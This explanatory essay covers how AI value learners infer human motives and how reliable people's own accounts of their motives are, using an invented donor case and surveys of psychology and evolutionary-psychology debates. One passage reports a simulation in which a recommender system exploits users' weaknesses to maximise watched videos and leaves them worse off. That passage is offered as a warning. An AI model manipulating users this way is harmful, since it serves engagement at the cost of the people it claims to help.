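# Accurate Psychological Models versus People's Own Account of Their Motives in AI Value Inference

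## When does an AI's model of a person conflict with the person's own account?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person values and acts on the inference. A video site that estimates a viewer's tastes from the films she finishes does this crudely. An assistant that ran someone's shopping, diary and charitable giving with little instruction would have to do it well. Developers turn to inference because programming human preferences directly is "difficult, verging on impossible", according to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022).

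The best-known method for inferring a person's values from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function, a formal statement of how good each action or outcome is, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly on it. The inverse method starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Developers who train chatbots on human feedback similarly assume that a reward function can explain people's choices between answers, and they fit one to those choices.

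### Wants and mistakes

People do not always do what serves their wants, because they forget, misjudge and give in to temptation. Researchers therefore explain behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is the process that turns those wants into behaviour, biases included. A system meant to help someone has to serve the wants and not the biases, so it has to tell them apart. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could forecast this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about their values.

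Much of the field treats mistakes as random noise. The usual formula, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the choice's expected utility and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random at β = 0 and approach optimal as β grows. For any β above zero, the option a person takes most often is the one with the highest utility, so the formula implies that a daily smoker values smoking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that human errors are systematic, so random noise cannot represent them. *Human irrationality* (2021) supports this objection, concluding that a system that assumes people are rational can end up with a worse estimate of their values than it had before it saw any behaviour.

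Evans and colleagues allowed for one systematic error, people's tendency to overweight nearby rewards. In their model, the value of a reward d steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The researchers then simulated a character walking through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and a chain of doughnut shops. In three walks, the character ended up with doughnuts twice and at the café once. A model without the bias infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model gave a 0.59 probability that the character prefers the café, since someone who sets out for the café but gives in to temptation near a doughnut shop can take the same walks. That probability is only slightly above even, but three walks provide little evidence.

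Gorman and Armstrong simulated the harm a recommender can do by exploiting users' weaknesses. The recommender picks one video a day from a thousand. Each user has five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, and both affect whether she watches to the end. A recommender with full data on both, built to maximise completed videos, got users to finish about 77% of the time and left them at about −2.4 on a scale where zero is the value of doing something else. One that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got users to finish only about 46% of the time but left them at about +3. The exact figures depend on how the simulation was set up. Gorman and Armstrong also labelled in advance which features were preferences and which were weaknesses, and real data doesn't come with those labels.

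### Folk psychology as the guide

People routinely judge which of each other's actions reflect their values and which are mistakes. They do this with folk psychology, the everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs, wants and slips. For example, someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and his anger is bad for the person he is shouting at. Gorman and Armstrong use this example to show that such judgements seem so trivial that programmers may build them in without noticing. They are still normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot settle what counts as a value or a mistake. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because the same behaviour fits many pairs of planner and reward function, a problem called underdetermination here. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational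 agents*.

Evans and colleagues judged their algorithm by folk psychology. They asked 120 people to rate explanations of the simulated character's routes, and counted it as a success that these people, like the algorithm, explained the detours by temptation. Stuart Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants* generalizes this idea. It argues that observers must share similar assumptions, because they mostly agree on when a man is angry or when drink has clouded his judgement, and it proposes that researchers extract those assumptions and give them to the machine. A commenter replied that a whole method of reading people can be mistaken, and that if one person is wrong about another's values, a system that copies the judgement also copies the error.

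Language models offered an easier way to get the assumptions, since they are trained on large amounts of text in which people explain one another. Armstrong's *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* describes a test of this on GPT-3, a 2020 model long since surpassed by its successors. He gave it two versions of a story in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov makes a weak queen move. When Kasparov was playing the computer Deep Blue for $700,000, GPT-3 answered that he certainly wanted to win. When he was playing his young daughter and trying to encourage her, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. The context determined whether the same move counted as a mistake. Armstrong cautions that the model works with descriptions, and that someone still has to connect its words to the things they describe.

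None of this shows that folk psychology predicts behaviour well. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) describes the range of views in a decades-long debate over how seriously to take it. Some philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are real inner causes of action. Daniel Dennett treats talk of them as a heuristic for quick and rough prediction, and those who follow him on this expect a mature cognitive science to identify the true causes of behaviour. The dispute used to have few practical consequences, because no other method predicted individuals any better in daily life. A value learner with years of a person's purchases, messages and movements could do better. Its best model may then explain her behaviour by motives that she does not recognise in herself, or does not want.

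### Mara and the food bank

In an invented case, Mara gives to a food bank and says she does it to help the hungry. She gives on 8 out of 10 occasions when the food bank publishes its donors' names, and on 3 out of 10 when gifts are anonymous.

A folk-psychological model based on Mara's own account predicts that she will give equally often whether her gifts are named or anonymous, since both feed the same people. The best single rate is 11 in 20, which predicts 5.5 gifts in each set of ten and is off by 2.5 both times. A better model predicts 8 named gifts and 3 anonymous ones by attributing to Mara a wish for recognition. She denies this and says that she does not care who knows.

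Twenty occasions is a small sample. If publication made no difference to her, eleven gifts would still split at least this unevenly about 7 times in 100. So suppose the pattern holds over many more appeals and in conditions new to the model, such as when the food bank begins to read out donors' names on local radio. Predictive accuracy is how well a model forecasts what a person will do, including in new conditions.

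A cynical neighbour could also have guessed that Mara was motivated by vanity, but that would only be one opinion against another. The model's attribution is backed by a record of forecasting her behaviour better than her own account of what moves her. That record still doesn't prove the motive. If Mara wanted only to feed the hungry, but tended to forget any appeal that came without a list of names, the data would look the same.

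Which account is right starts to matter when the system acts. Suppose an assistant manages Mara's charitable giving. If it uses her own account, it treats the seven missed anonymous appeals as lapses and sets up a standing transfer to correct them. If it uses the model that better predicts her behavior, it may look for charity dinners with a printed list of patrons and skip the anonymous appeals.

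### Denied and disowned motives

Mara says that she doesn't have the motive. An addict who admits his craving and hates it objects to a model for a different reason, since he agrees that its description of him is accurate. Harry Frankfurt gave the standard analysis of this case in a 1971 paper, which Pomona College's course notes explain. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that actually moves you to act. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him, so he can say that the force which moves him is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who has the same craving but has never considered whether he would like to be without it.

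Mara's wish for recognition is a denied motive, one that the model attributes to a person who says she does not have it. The addict's craving is a disowned motive, one that a person admits to but does not want. Both are rejected motives, but they call for different evidence. Whether Mara has the wish is at least partly a question of fact, so further observation could count for or against her account. She might be right, or she might be self-deceived, holding a false view of her motives because it is flattering or useful. No one disputes that the addict has the craving, so better forecasts of his drug use would not settle the disagreement. He disputes whether a system that acts for him should treat the craving as something he values.

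A person can come to disown a motive she first denied. Mara might look at the figures, concede that the published names do draw her, and dislike the discovery. Or she might shrug and say that everyone enjoys being thanked, in which case she no longer rejects the motive and she and the model agree.

### What a value learner might track

Behaviour is the easiest thing to track. Economists call the preferences inferred from it revealed preferences, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that in practice much work on aligning AI gives users what their choices or clicks suggest they want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists several problems with this approach. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. Some wish harm on others. People who have had little all their lives may come to want little. Behaviour also gives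 no information about preferences in rare situations, such as emergencies. For Mara, this approach yields a preference for giving in public.

A system could instead go by stated wishes, which for Mara means feeding the hungry. But people may not report their preferences honestly, and the phrasing of a question can sway the answer, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes. Companies have moved away from stated wishes for business reasons. Gorman and Armstrong recount that Netflix first used customers' DVD ratings, then found that customers' behavior was more useful to the business and turned to engagement, and later to retention.

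What a person would endorse on reflection is harder to find out than either. To endorse a motive is to approve of it, on reflection, as one you want to act on. Gabriel discusses a related idea, informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she were rational and informed. He points out that nobody can observe these directly, so the designer has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences that people show. Endorsement requires something more, since a rational and informed person may still have a desire she would rather be without. Nobody yet knows what Mara would endorse, because she has not had a chance to see the figures and think about them.

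Researchers are often unclear about which of these they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most do not define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

### Two standards

There are two standards for judging whether an inferred value is correct. Under the accuracy standard, a motive is one of a person's values if the model that best predicts her behavior, in both familiar and new conditions, includes it. Under the endorsement standard, it is one of her values only if, on reflection, she would approve of it and want to act on it.

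The accuracy standard differs from following behaviour. A model that predicts the addict well must predict not only his drug-taking but also that he will enrol in a clinic, throw away his supply on a good day and accept a pill that would end the craving. It can hardly do so without attributing to him a wish to be free of the drug. Both the craving and the wish to stop therefore count under the accuracy standard, while only the wish to stop counts under the endorsement standard.

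The endorsement standard depends on what people would approve of after reflection, not simply on what they say now. Mara denied her recognition motive before she saw the evidence, and on reflection she might approve of it. The motive would then meet both standards. The standards conflict if Mara studies the record, hears the explanation, takes all the time she wants, and still says she doesn't want to act on this motive, while the model that includes it continues to predict her behavior better than any model without it.

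## How often are people wrong about their own motives?

Mara says she does not care who knows about her gifts. How much her denial should count against a model that predicts her well depends partly on how well people know why they act. Psychologists have tested this for half a century, usually by changing something in a person's surroundings, checking whether the change affects what she does, and then asking for her reasons. If the change affected her behaviour and she denies it, she is wrong about one of the causes.

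This work gives no general error rate, because researchers pick situations where they expect people to be wrong. It does give a fair idea of which self-reports fail and how badly.

### Causes of a single choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known example of people being wrong about their own motives. In a supposed consumer survey, 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In another version, with four different nightgowns, 378 people also favoured the right-most one.

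In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Some pairs hinted at a later answer, so that a student who had learned "ocean" and "moon" might be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The hints raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that they had probably had an effect. But these reports bore little relation to the hints' actual effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word more than twice as many people reported an influence as could have been influenced.

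People also report influences that seem to have had no effect. In one study, researchers gave 152 students an excerpt from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students got a version without a description of the messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving students found the excerpt, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have much the same effect.

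That last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of all these errors. They argued that people explain their own behavior by applying a general theory of what usually motivates people, not by observing the cause through introspection. An outsider could apply the same theory equally well. On this view, people's explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

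People sometimes reject the real cause of their behavior even when it is explained to them. In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, volunteers who took a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling then tolerated four times as much electric current as others did. The researchers thought these volunteers had blamed the pill for symptoms that the shocks had caused, but only 3 of 12 said they had done so. When the experimenter explained the whole theory, they typically found it interesting and thought that many people probably reacted that way, but said that they themselves had not. These interviews were few and informal, and the volunteers may have been right that no such reasoning took place, but their accounts still left out the pill, which had made the difference.

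Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits in their studies. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they admitted that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. Some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. A hint that raises the rate of an answer from 10% to 20% is at most one cause among several, so a student who says she answered "Tide" because her mother uses it may be naming a more important cause.

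Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a more basic objection to the stocking study in their 2014 review *Unconscious influences on decision making*. They argued that the interviewers asked about the wrong cause. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and keeps the later pair whenever she sees no difference. By the end, she believes the last pair is at least as good as the others, and she chooses it for that reason. If she then says that she liked its quality, she is correctly reporting her immediate reason. Position affected her only through the order in which she looked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that a person could observe only the process in herself.

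This objection matters for value learning because the shoppers failed to recognize a cause of their choices, not a motive. Nobody in the study wanted stockings because they were on the right, so a system could predict the shoppers' choices from position without learning anything they valued. The stocking study also seems never to have been directly replicated, and its sample of 52 shoppers is small given how much later writers have relied on it.

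### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden, found a way to show when an individual's explanation of a choice is wrong. Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group had favoured the right-hand stockings, and any single shopper might have chosen them for another reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

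In 354 trials, the face a person had chosen was switched for another before they explained their choice. People noticed the switch at once in 46 of these trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when every later sign of suspicion is counted. Most explained the choice they had not made, in about as much detail and with as much confidence as they explained their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

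Other groups have produced the effect too. In McLaughlin and Somerville's *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013), 100 people making financial choices detected at most about 37% of the switches. Detection can depend heavily on how alike the options are. In an experiment where people handled everyday objects inside a box, they caught about 22% of switches between similar objects but 70% of those between distinctive ones.

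The most serious challenge is that people may notice a switch without mentioning it. Johansson and colleagues counted a switch as undetected if the person did not mention it, but they had not asked people to speak up. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two computer versions of the experiment, with 64 people in total. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped their choice eight times in 30 trials. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later revealed the trick and asked which trials had been swapped, people identified 84% of them. Ten of the 41 had never objected, yet they identified nearly seven of their eight swaps on average. Nine of those ten said they had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

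The evidence from faces, the material Johansson and Hall had used, is weaker. The 23 people in the second experiment objected to 60% of the swaps and later identified only 43% of the total. They could pick out 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. Memory may account for part of this, since they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had objected to. Their pupils widened at swapped faces even when they never reported the swap. The researchers took this as a sign that people had noticed, but a pupil can react to an unexpected picture without the person being aware of it. So the researchers have shown that choice blindness is less common than the early figures imply, but not that it never happens.

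Eight of the ten silent participants in the first experiment also said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they had not chosen. They apparently knew the choice was not theirs and explained it anyway because someone had asked. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that people do not know what they chose, and a reason given on request is weaker evidence of what motivated them.

### Generosity, fairness and what the neighbours do

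Shoppers had little reason to deny that position mattered, other than to avoid looking foolish. People have more reason to deny other influences. In the 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley ran the classic bystander experiments, which found that a person who hears an emergency is less likely to help when other people can hear it too. Nisbett and Wilson recount that Latané and Darley asked their subjects in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and the subjects persistently denied it. People who only read a description of the experiments were no more accurate, and also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

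Jessica Nolan and colleagues tested a milder form of social influence in *Normative Social Influence Is Underdetected*, published in 2008. They surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy at home. Respondents rated what other people did as the least important reason for saving, behind reasons such as protecting the environment and saving money. But their beliefs about how much others were saving predicted their own reported saving better than their other beliefs did. This correlation could have arisen because people who save energy assume that their neighbours do too, so the researchers also ran a field experiment, leaving notices on people's doors. The notice saying that most neighbours were conserving cut energy use more than notices giving other reasons, but residents rated it the least motivating.

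The effect of such messages has held up on a large scale. In 2011 the economist Hunt Allcott analysed a programme in which the company Opower mailed households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. Across about 600,000 households, the letters reduced use by around 2%. This supports the claim that neighbours influence energy use, but it is little evidence of whether recipients recognised that influence, which far fewer studies have examined. It also doesn't show why households responded. A household may copy its neighbours to win their approval, or because it takes their behaviour as a sign that saving energy is worthwhile.

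The social psychologist Daniel Batson studied people who want to look fair without giving anything up. From 1997 on, he and his colleagues had students assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another student they would never meet. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The experimenters supplied a coin and mentioned that many people thought a toss was the fairest way to decide. The students decided in private, and about half tossed the coin.

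Among those who did not toss the coin, 80 to 90% gave themselves the better task. Among those who did, 85 to 90% also ended up with it, though a fair coin would give it to only about half. This implies that about 70 to 80% of those who lost the toss ignored the result. Yet those who tossed the coin rated their way of deciding as more moral than those who hadn't rated theirs. When the researchers had students decide while facing a mirror, which makes people more conscious of their own standards, about half of those who tossed the coin got the better task.

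Each study had only a few dozen students, but Batson's laboratory found the same pattern in one experiment after another. The pattern's implications for self-knowledge are less clear. A student who loses the toss and takes the good task anyway may have deceived herself into thinking the result was ambiguous, or she may know that she cheated and be lying to the experimenter. Either way, her claim that she decided fairly misleads anyone who relies on it.

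Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked people to predict their own behavior, which avoids the problem of what they remember or admit about the past. *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000) reports that 83% of the Cornell students they asked before a charity flower sale said they would buy at least one daffodil. Those students expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one, and 43% of them did so themselves. In another study, students predicted that, if asked, they would give $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that others would give $1.83. Students whom the researchers actually asked to donate gave $1.53 on average.

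The students were fairly good at predicting people in general and much worse at predicting themselves. Epley and Dunning traced part of the gap to how people use evidence. When they told students how others had actually behaved, the students adjusted their predictions for their peers but largely left their predictions for themselves alone. Other studies by Dunning and colleagues have also found that people overestimate their own generosity, although in a 2008 comparison Emily Balcetis, Dunning and Richard Miller found that people from more collectivist cultures predicted theirs more accurately. A student can overestimate her generosity without misreading her motives, because she may truly want to help and fail to foresee that she'll be in a hurry on the day. But anyone who infers her motives from what she says she would do will overestimate how strongly she is motivated to be generous.

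### Motives scored from stories

The findings so far concern particular choices. David McClelland, a psychologist at Harvard, made a broader claim, that people have two sets of lasting motives and that questionnaires reach only one of them. He worked on this from the late 1940s and set it out with Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger in a 1989 paper, *How Do Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives Differ?*

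To measure implicit motives, researchers show people a few ambiguous pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger, and ask them to write a short story about each. Trained coders, or more recently software, count the themes in the stories. A character who wants to do a job better than before counts towards the achievement motive, one who wants to impress or control others towards the power motive, and one who wants to make or keep a friend towards the affiliation motive. Self-attributed motives are those people report on questionnaires, which ask, for instance, whether they enjoy difficult tasks.

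Story scores and questionnaire scores for the same motive are only weakly correlated. If both methods measured the same thing, people who scored high on one would usually score high on the other. A 2014 meta-analysis by Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss, covering 49 papers and about 6,000 participants, found an overall correlation of 0.13, so each measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. For the power motive, which is closest to the wish for status that people often reject, the correlation was about 0.04.

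Measurement error can lower a correlation, and story scores are noisy, since a person's score from one picture is a poor predictor of her score from the next. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. If the reliability is 0.5 for the stories and 0.8 for the questionnaires, an observed correlation of 0.13 becomes 0.13/√0.4, or about 0.21, so noise at that level could not hide a strong link.

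A weak link does not by itself show that people are mistaken, because the story scores might not measure anything important. McClelland replied that the two measures predict different behaviour, with implicit motives predicting what people do spontaneously over long periods and self-attributed motives predicting deliberate choices, especially when a situation makes clear what others expect. He and Richard Boyatzis scored stories that managers wrote when they joined the telephone company AT&T. Among managers in non-technical jobs, a strong power motive combined with a weak affiliation motive was associated with promotion 8 and 16 years later.

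If McClelland is right, a manager who denies wanting power may be correctly reporting her self-attributed motives. She would be wrong only if she took that report to cover all her motives. A value learner that treated her story score as her real motive and her questionnaire answers as a way of hiding it would be going beyond the evidence, in which both measures predict something.

### How much people do know

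One of Newell and Shanks's two main complaints about the wider literature on unconscious influence was that many famous results do not hold up. Psychologists once cited "elderly priming" as a leading example of such influence. In the original study, people who had handled words associated with old age then walked more slowly, without knowing why. A team led by Stéphane Doyen repeated the experiment with a larger sample and objective measurement of walking speed and did not find the effect, according to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026). Replication Index also lists failed replications, including a large preregistered one, of "professor priming", in which thinking about professors supposedly improved quiz performance. Claims that people choose better after a distraction than after conscious thought have also held up poorly. Dozens of experiments had given mixed results before *On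 making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on a large scale.

Their other complaint was that researchers tested awareness badly. A good test has to ask about the factor that drives the behaviour, ask promptly, and be as sensitive as the measure of behaviour it is compared with. Otherwise a person may know something that the test misses. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017), an essay, accepts much of this criticism but still holds that unconscious influences are strong. It notes that when researchers repeat such experiments and word the question differently, subjects have often turned out to know the pattern.

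That complaint applies to older work on how people weigh the features of their options. In 1972 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to various facts about a company, and compared the answers with the weights implied by their judgements. The correlation was only 0.34, according to the same essay. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) point out that work of this period assumed everybody adds up all the features, but only 40% of people in their own data did. The others used shortcuts, such as going by a single feature, and an analysis that ignores shortcuts can make an accurate person look wrong.

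Morris and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine features such as size and traffic noise or plot and dialogue. They then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants in the home studies had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also described the experiment to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

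To test whether participants were merely applying the common theories that Nisbett and Wilson had described, the researchers showed each person's choices to an outside observer and paid observers for accuracy. Observers did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people apparently had information about themselves that their choices alone did not reveal. This is the strongest evidence against the view that self-interpretation is guesswork.

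This study is limited as evidence about motives people reject, because participants knew they should pay attention to how they chose, the experimenters listed the nine features for them, and caring about traffic noise is not shameful. Only 35 to 47% correctly reported the method they had used to turn weights into a choice, though guessing would give about 17%. A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less insight with food. Only 12.9% of 471 people named the feature that mattered most in their choices, barely above the 11% expected from guessing among nine features. But Farber inferred which feature mattered most from only 27 choices per person, so some mismatches may reflect errors in the estimates rather than in self-knowledge.

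In a 2010 paper, *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Simine Vazire tested whether people judge their own personalities better than others do. She had 165 students rate themselves, collected ratings of each student from four friends and up to four strangers, and then gave the students behavioural tests. The students were the best judges of traits related to anxiety, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intelligence and creativity, on which people like to think well of themselves. Everyone judged talkativeness and other visible traits about equally well. Vazire measured traits, not motives, but the same reasoning would mean that people describe their feelings accurately when they have no wish to hide them, and judge themselves poorly on qualities that affect their self-esteem.

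### Which self-reports are weakest

People are least reliable when they explain a single choice that was decided by something they do not normally count as a reason. They miss real influences and report imaginary ones, and their errors resemble what outsiders would guess. But the influences in these experiments, such as a product's position or a word learned earlier, are often not motives, so failing to notice them is weak evidence about whether people know what they want.

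People's reports about socially desirable motives err mostly in one direction, towards generosity and fairness, so an observer can allow for the error. In Epley and Dunning's studies, a student's prediction for her peers was a better guide to her own behaviour than her prediction for herself. Mara's denial is a report of this kind, so the experiments give good reason to trust it less. They do not show that she has the motive she denies, because a general tendency to understate unflattering motives does not make every denial false.

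The evidence against people's reports of their lasting goals is the weakest. Morris and colleagues found that people knew fairly well what they were weighing across a hundred choices, and the gap between McClelland's two kinds of motive may mean that questionnaires are incomplete rather than wrong. Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about a goal that someone has pursued for years. On this evidence, Mara's statement that she wants to feed the hungry is more trustworthy than her statement that recognition has nothing to do with it.

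## Is a hidden motive a goal or only a function of the behaviour?

Even if the model is right that recognition has something to do with Mara's giving, "She does it for status" could mean at least three things. The function claim is that giving in public raised the status of her ancestors, who left more descendants as a result, and that she inherited the tendency. The habit claim is that people thanked and admired her when she gave in the past, and that their praise built a habit. The goal claim is that she wants status now and adjusts what she does to get it, whether or not she is aware of this.

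Only the goal claim is plainly about a motive that Mara has now and could be wrong to deny. People probably like sweet tastes because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but someone who buys diet cola is not secretly after energy. She wants the sweetness and is glad to have it without the calories.

### Two meanings of "in order to"

The philosopher David Buller traced much of the confusion between goals and functions to the phrase "in order to", in an essay that the evolutionary psychologist Ed Hagen reproduced with replies in *Response to Buller*. If Buller goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, a mental representation of getting ice cream helps cause him to go. If a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother into heat, the phrase means only that killing cubs had this effect in the past and that lions who did it left more offspring because of it, so the lion need not have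 any idea of the result.

Buller argued that people do not unconsciously pursue reproduction, because they are clever and would be much better at it if it were their goal. Men would queue to donate to sperm banks, an example he took from the psychologist David Buss, and women would forget their contraceptive pills more often. The simpler explanation is that people want sex, love and the welfare of their children, and these wants led their ancestors to reproduce.

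Hagen largely accepted this, but denied that most evolutionary psychologists think otherwise. He also pointed out that everyday language can lack words for things people experience. Some societies have colour words only for black and white, yet experiments show that their members can tell red from green. Similarly, someone might have a distinct wish that her community has no name for. So Buller's argument counts against a hidden wish for offspring, but does not show that folk psychology lists every motive.

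His argument also suggests a general test. Someone who has a goal should take obvious new opportunities to achieve it.

### The case for hidden motives

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the software engineer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson made the best-known recent case that people hide their motives from themselves. They argue that human brains evolved partly to get ahead socially, often by devious means, and that people do better at this if their motives appear kinder than they are. They also argue that the less people know about their own selfishness, the better they can hide it. They apply this to laughter, art, education, politics, religion and charity.

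Hanson described the method in *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. He looks for details of an activity that are puzzling on the usual explanation, and asks whether another explanation fits them better. The usual explanation of charity is that donors want to help. Shortform's *Why Do People Donate to Charity*, a summary of the argument in Simler and Hanson's book, lists several details that don't fit. Donors favour well-known charities such as United Way over obscure ones that might do more good. They respond to peer pressure and to whether others can see them give. They are also more likely to give when asked by an attractive member of the sex they are interested in. Simler and Hanson's explanation is that donors want to get credit and display favourable qualities.

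In the 1990s the economist William Harbaugh studied donation records from charities that publish donors' names in bands by size of gift, such as $500 to $999. Donors tended to give the minimum for their band, which makes sense if they care about what the published list shows.

Each of these details also has a more innocent explanation. A donor with no time to investigate may choose United Way because she trusts it, and a charming person's request is harder to refuse. Together, the details are still good evidence that something besides the wish to help affects giving, but they are weaker evidence that the donor has a hidden goal. Most people who give to an attractive stranger on the street have no prospect of meeting them again, so an inherited or learned tendency to favour attractive people explains the gift at least as well as a plan to impress.

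Some babblers, which are birds that live in groups, help their groupmates and earn what the biologist Amotz Zahavi calls prestige. According to Nat Eliason's notes on the book, males with more prestige mate more often, and the dominant male is less likely to drive them out of the group. Natural selection could favour helping for these reasons even if no babbler had any notion of prestige.

Showing that a tendency would have been useful does not establish its function either. In *Problems in evolutionary psychology*, a blogger points out that the right genetic variation must also have existed, and that each intermediate stage must have brought some benefit.

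### Why self-deception might pay

Sigmund Freud treated self-deception mainly as a defence against painful thoughts. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers instead proposed that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others better. Someone who believes her own story doesn't show the signs that can give a liar away. She also avoids the mental effort of keeping track of a lie, and others may punish her less if they discover the truth. Self-deception can also make people overconfident, which brings other social advantages.

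Self-deception raises the puzzle of how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind keeps some of its processes separate. A person can have an unconscious memory or attitude that differs from her conscious one, and can act automatically in ways she would not choose deliberately.

Simler and Hanson add, as Eliason also notes, that hiding knowledge from oneself helps only when other people can partly see into one's mind and when they are judging and handing out rewards or punishments. Both conditions hold for Mara, whose friends can watch her face as she talks about the food bank and will think less of her if she seems vain.

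The theory explains how Mara could have a status goal and sincerely deny it, but it gives no independent reason to think she has one. A woman who cared only about feeding the hungry would deny having such a goal just as sincerely.

### Yudkowsky's boundary

In *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was then blogging alongside Hanson, objected to the way Hanson talked about motives. Yudkowsky accepted that humans have each emotion because it helped their ancestors to reproduce, "full stop", but denied that this makes the emotion insincere. For example, he thought the logician Raymond Smullyan wrote logic puzzles in informal language because he wanted readers to understand, and not just to show that he had enough status to get away with it. Hanson replied that humans evolved to do what signals high status and to believe, when possible, that they did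 it for nobler reasons. He later added that Smullyan may well have consciously wanted to be understood, and said that he himself tended to focus on more distant causes.

With that clarification, much of the disagreement disappears, because Hanson's point about Smullyan can be true as a claim about function. But readers who see the phrase "hidden motives" are likely to interpret it as a claim about goals.

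The next day Yudkowsky argued that the two kinds of explanation predict different behaviour. His example was the idea that managers are rude to subordinates to signal status. If the rudeness comes directly from an evolved tendency, managers might be just as rude when posting anonymously online, where it can't raise their status. If they are rude because they expect it to impress people, consciously or not, the style of rudeness should vary between cultures, as clothes do, and they should be rudest in front of those they most want to impress. A commenter compared this to two machines that both answer "5" to 2 + 3, one by retrieving a stored answer and the other by working it out. Only the second gives the right answer to 11 + 7.

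Yudkowsky also cited a 1989 study of grief by Charles Crawford and colleagues, which he knew only from a summary. The grief that people associated with a child's death varied with the child's age, following the number of children someone of that age could expect to have in a hunter-gatherer society rather than a modern one. He took this as a sign that parents' grief is sincere, because grief used as a strategy should have adjusted to modern conditions. The study is weak support for this, since its participants estimated grief over imagined deaths.

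Anna Salamon, another commenter, objected that human motives do not divide so neatly. A person's fear of heights depends partly on what she believes about a particular cliff, partly on whether she has fallen before, and partly on an inherited tendency to develop such fears. Hanson agreed that most actions have several sources. They are probably right, and Mara's giving may well combine inherited tendency, habit and goal. An experiment can still show how much her behaviour changes when the prospect of status disappears.

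### Evidence that people want status

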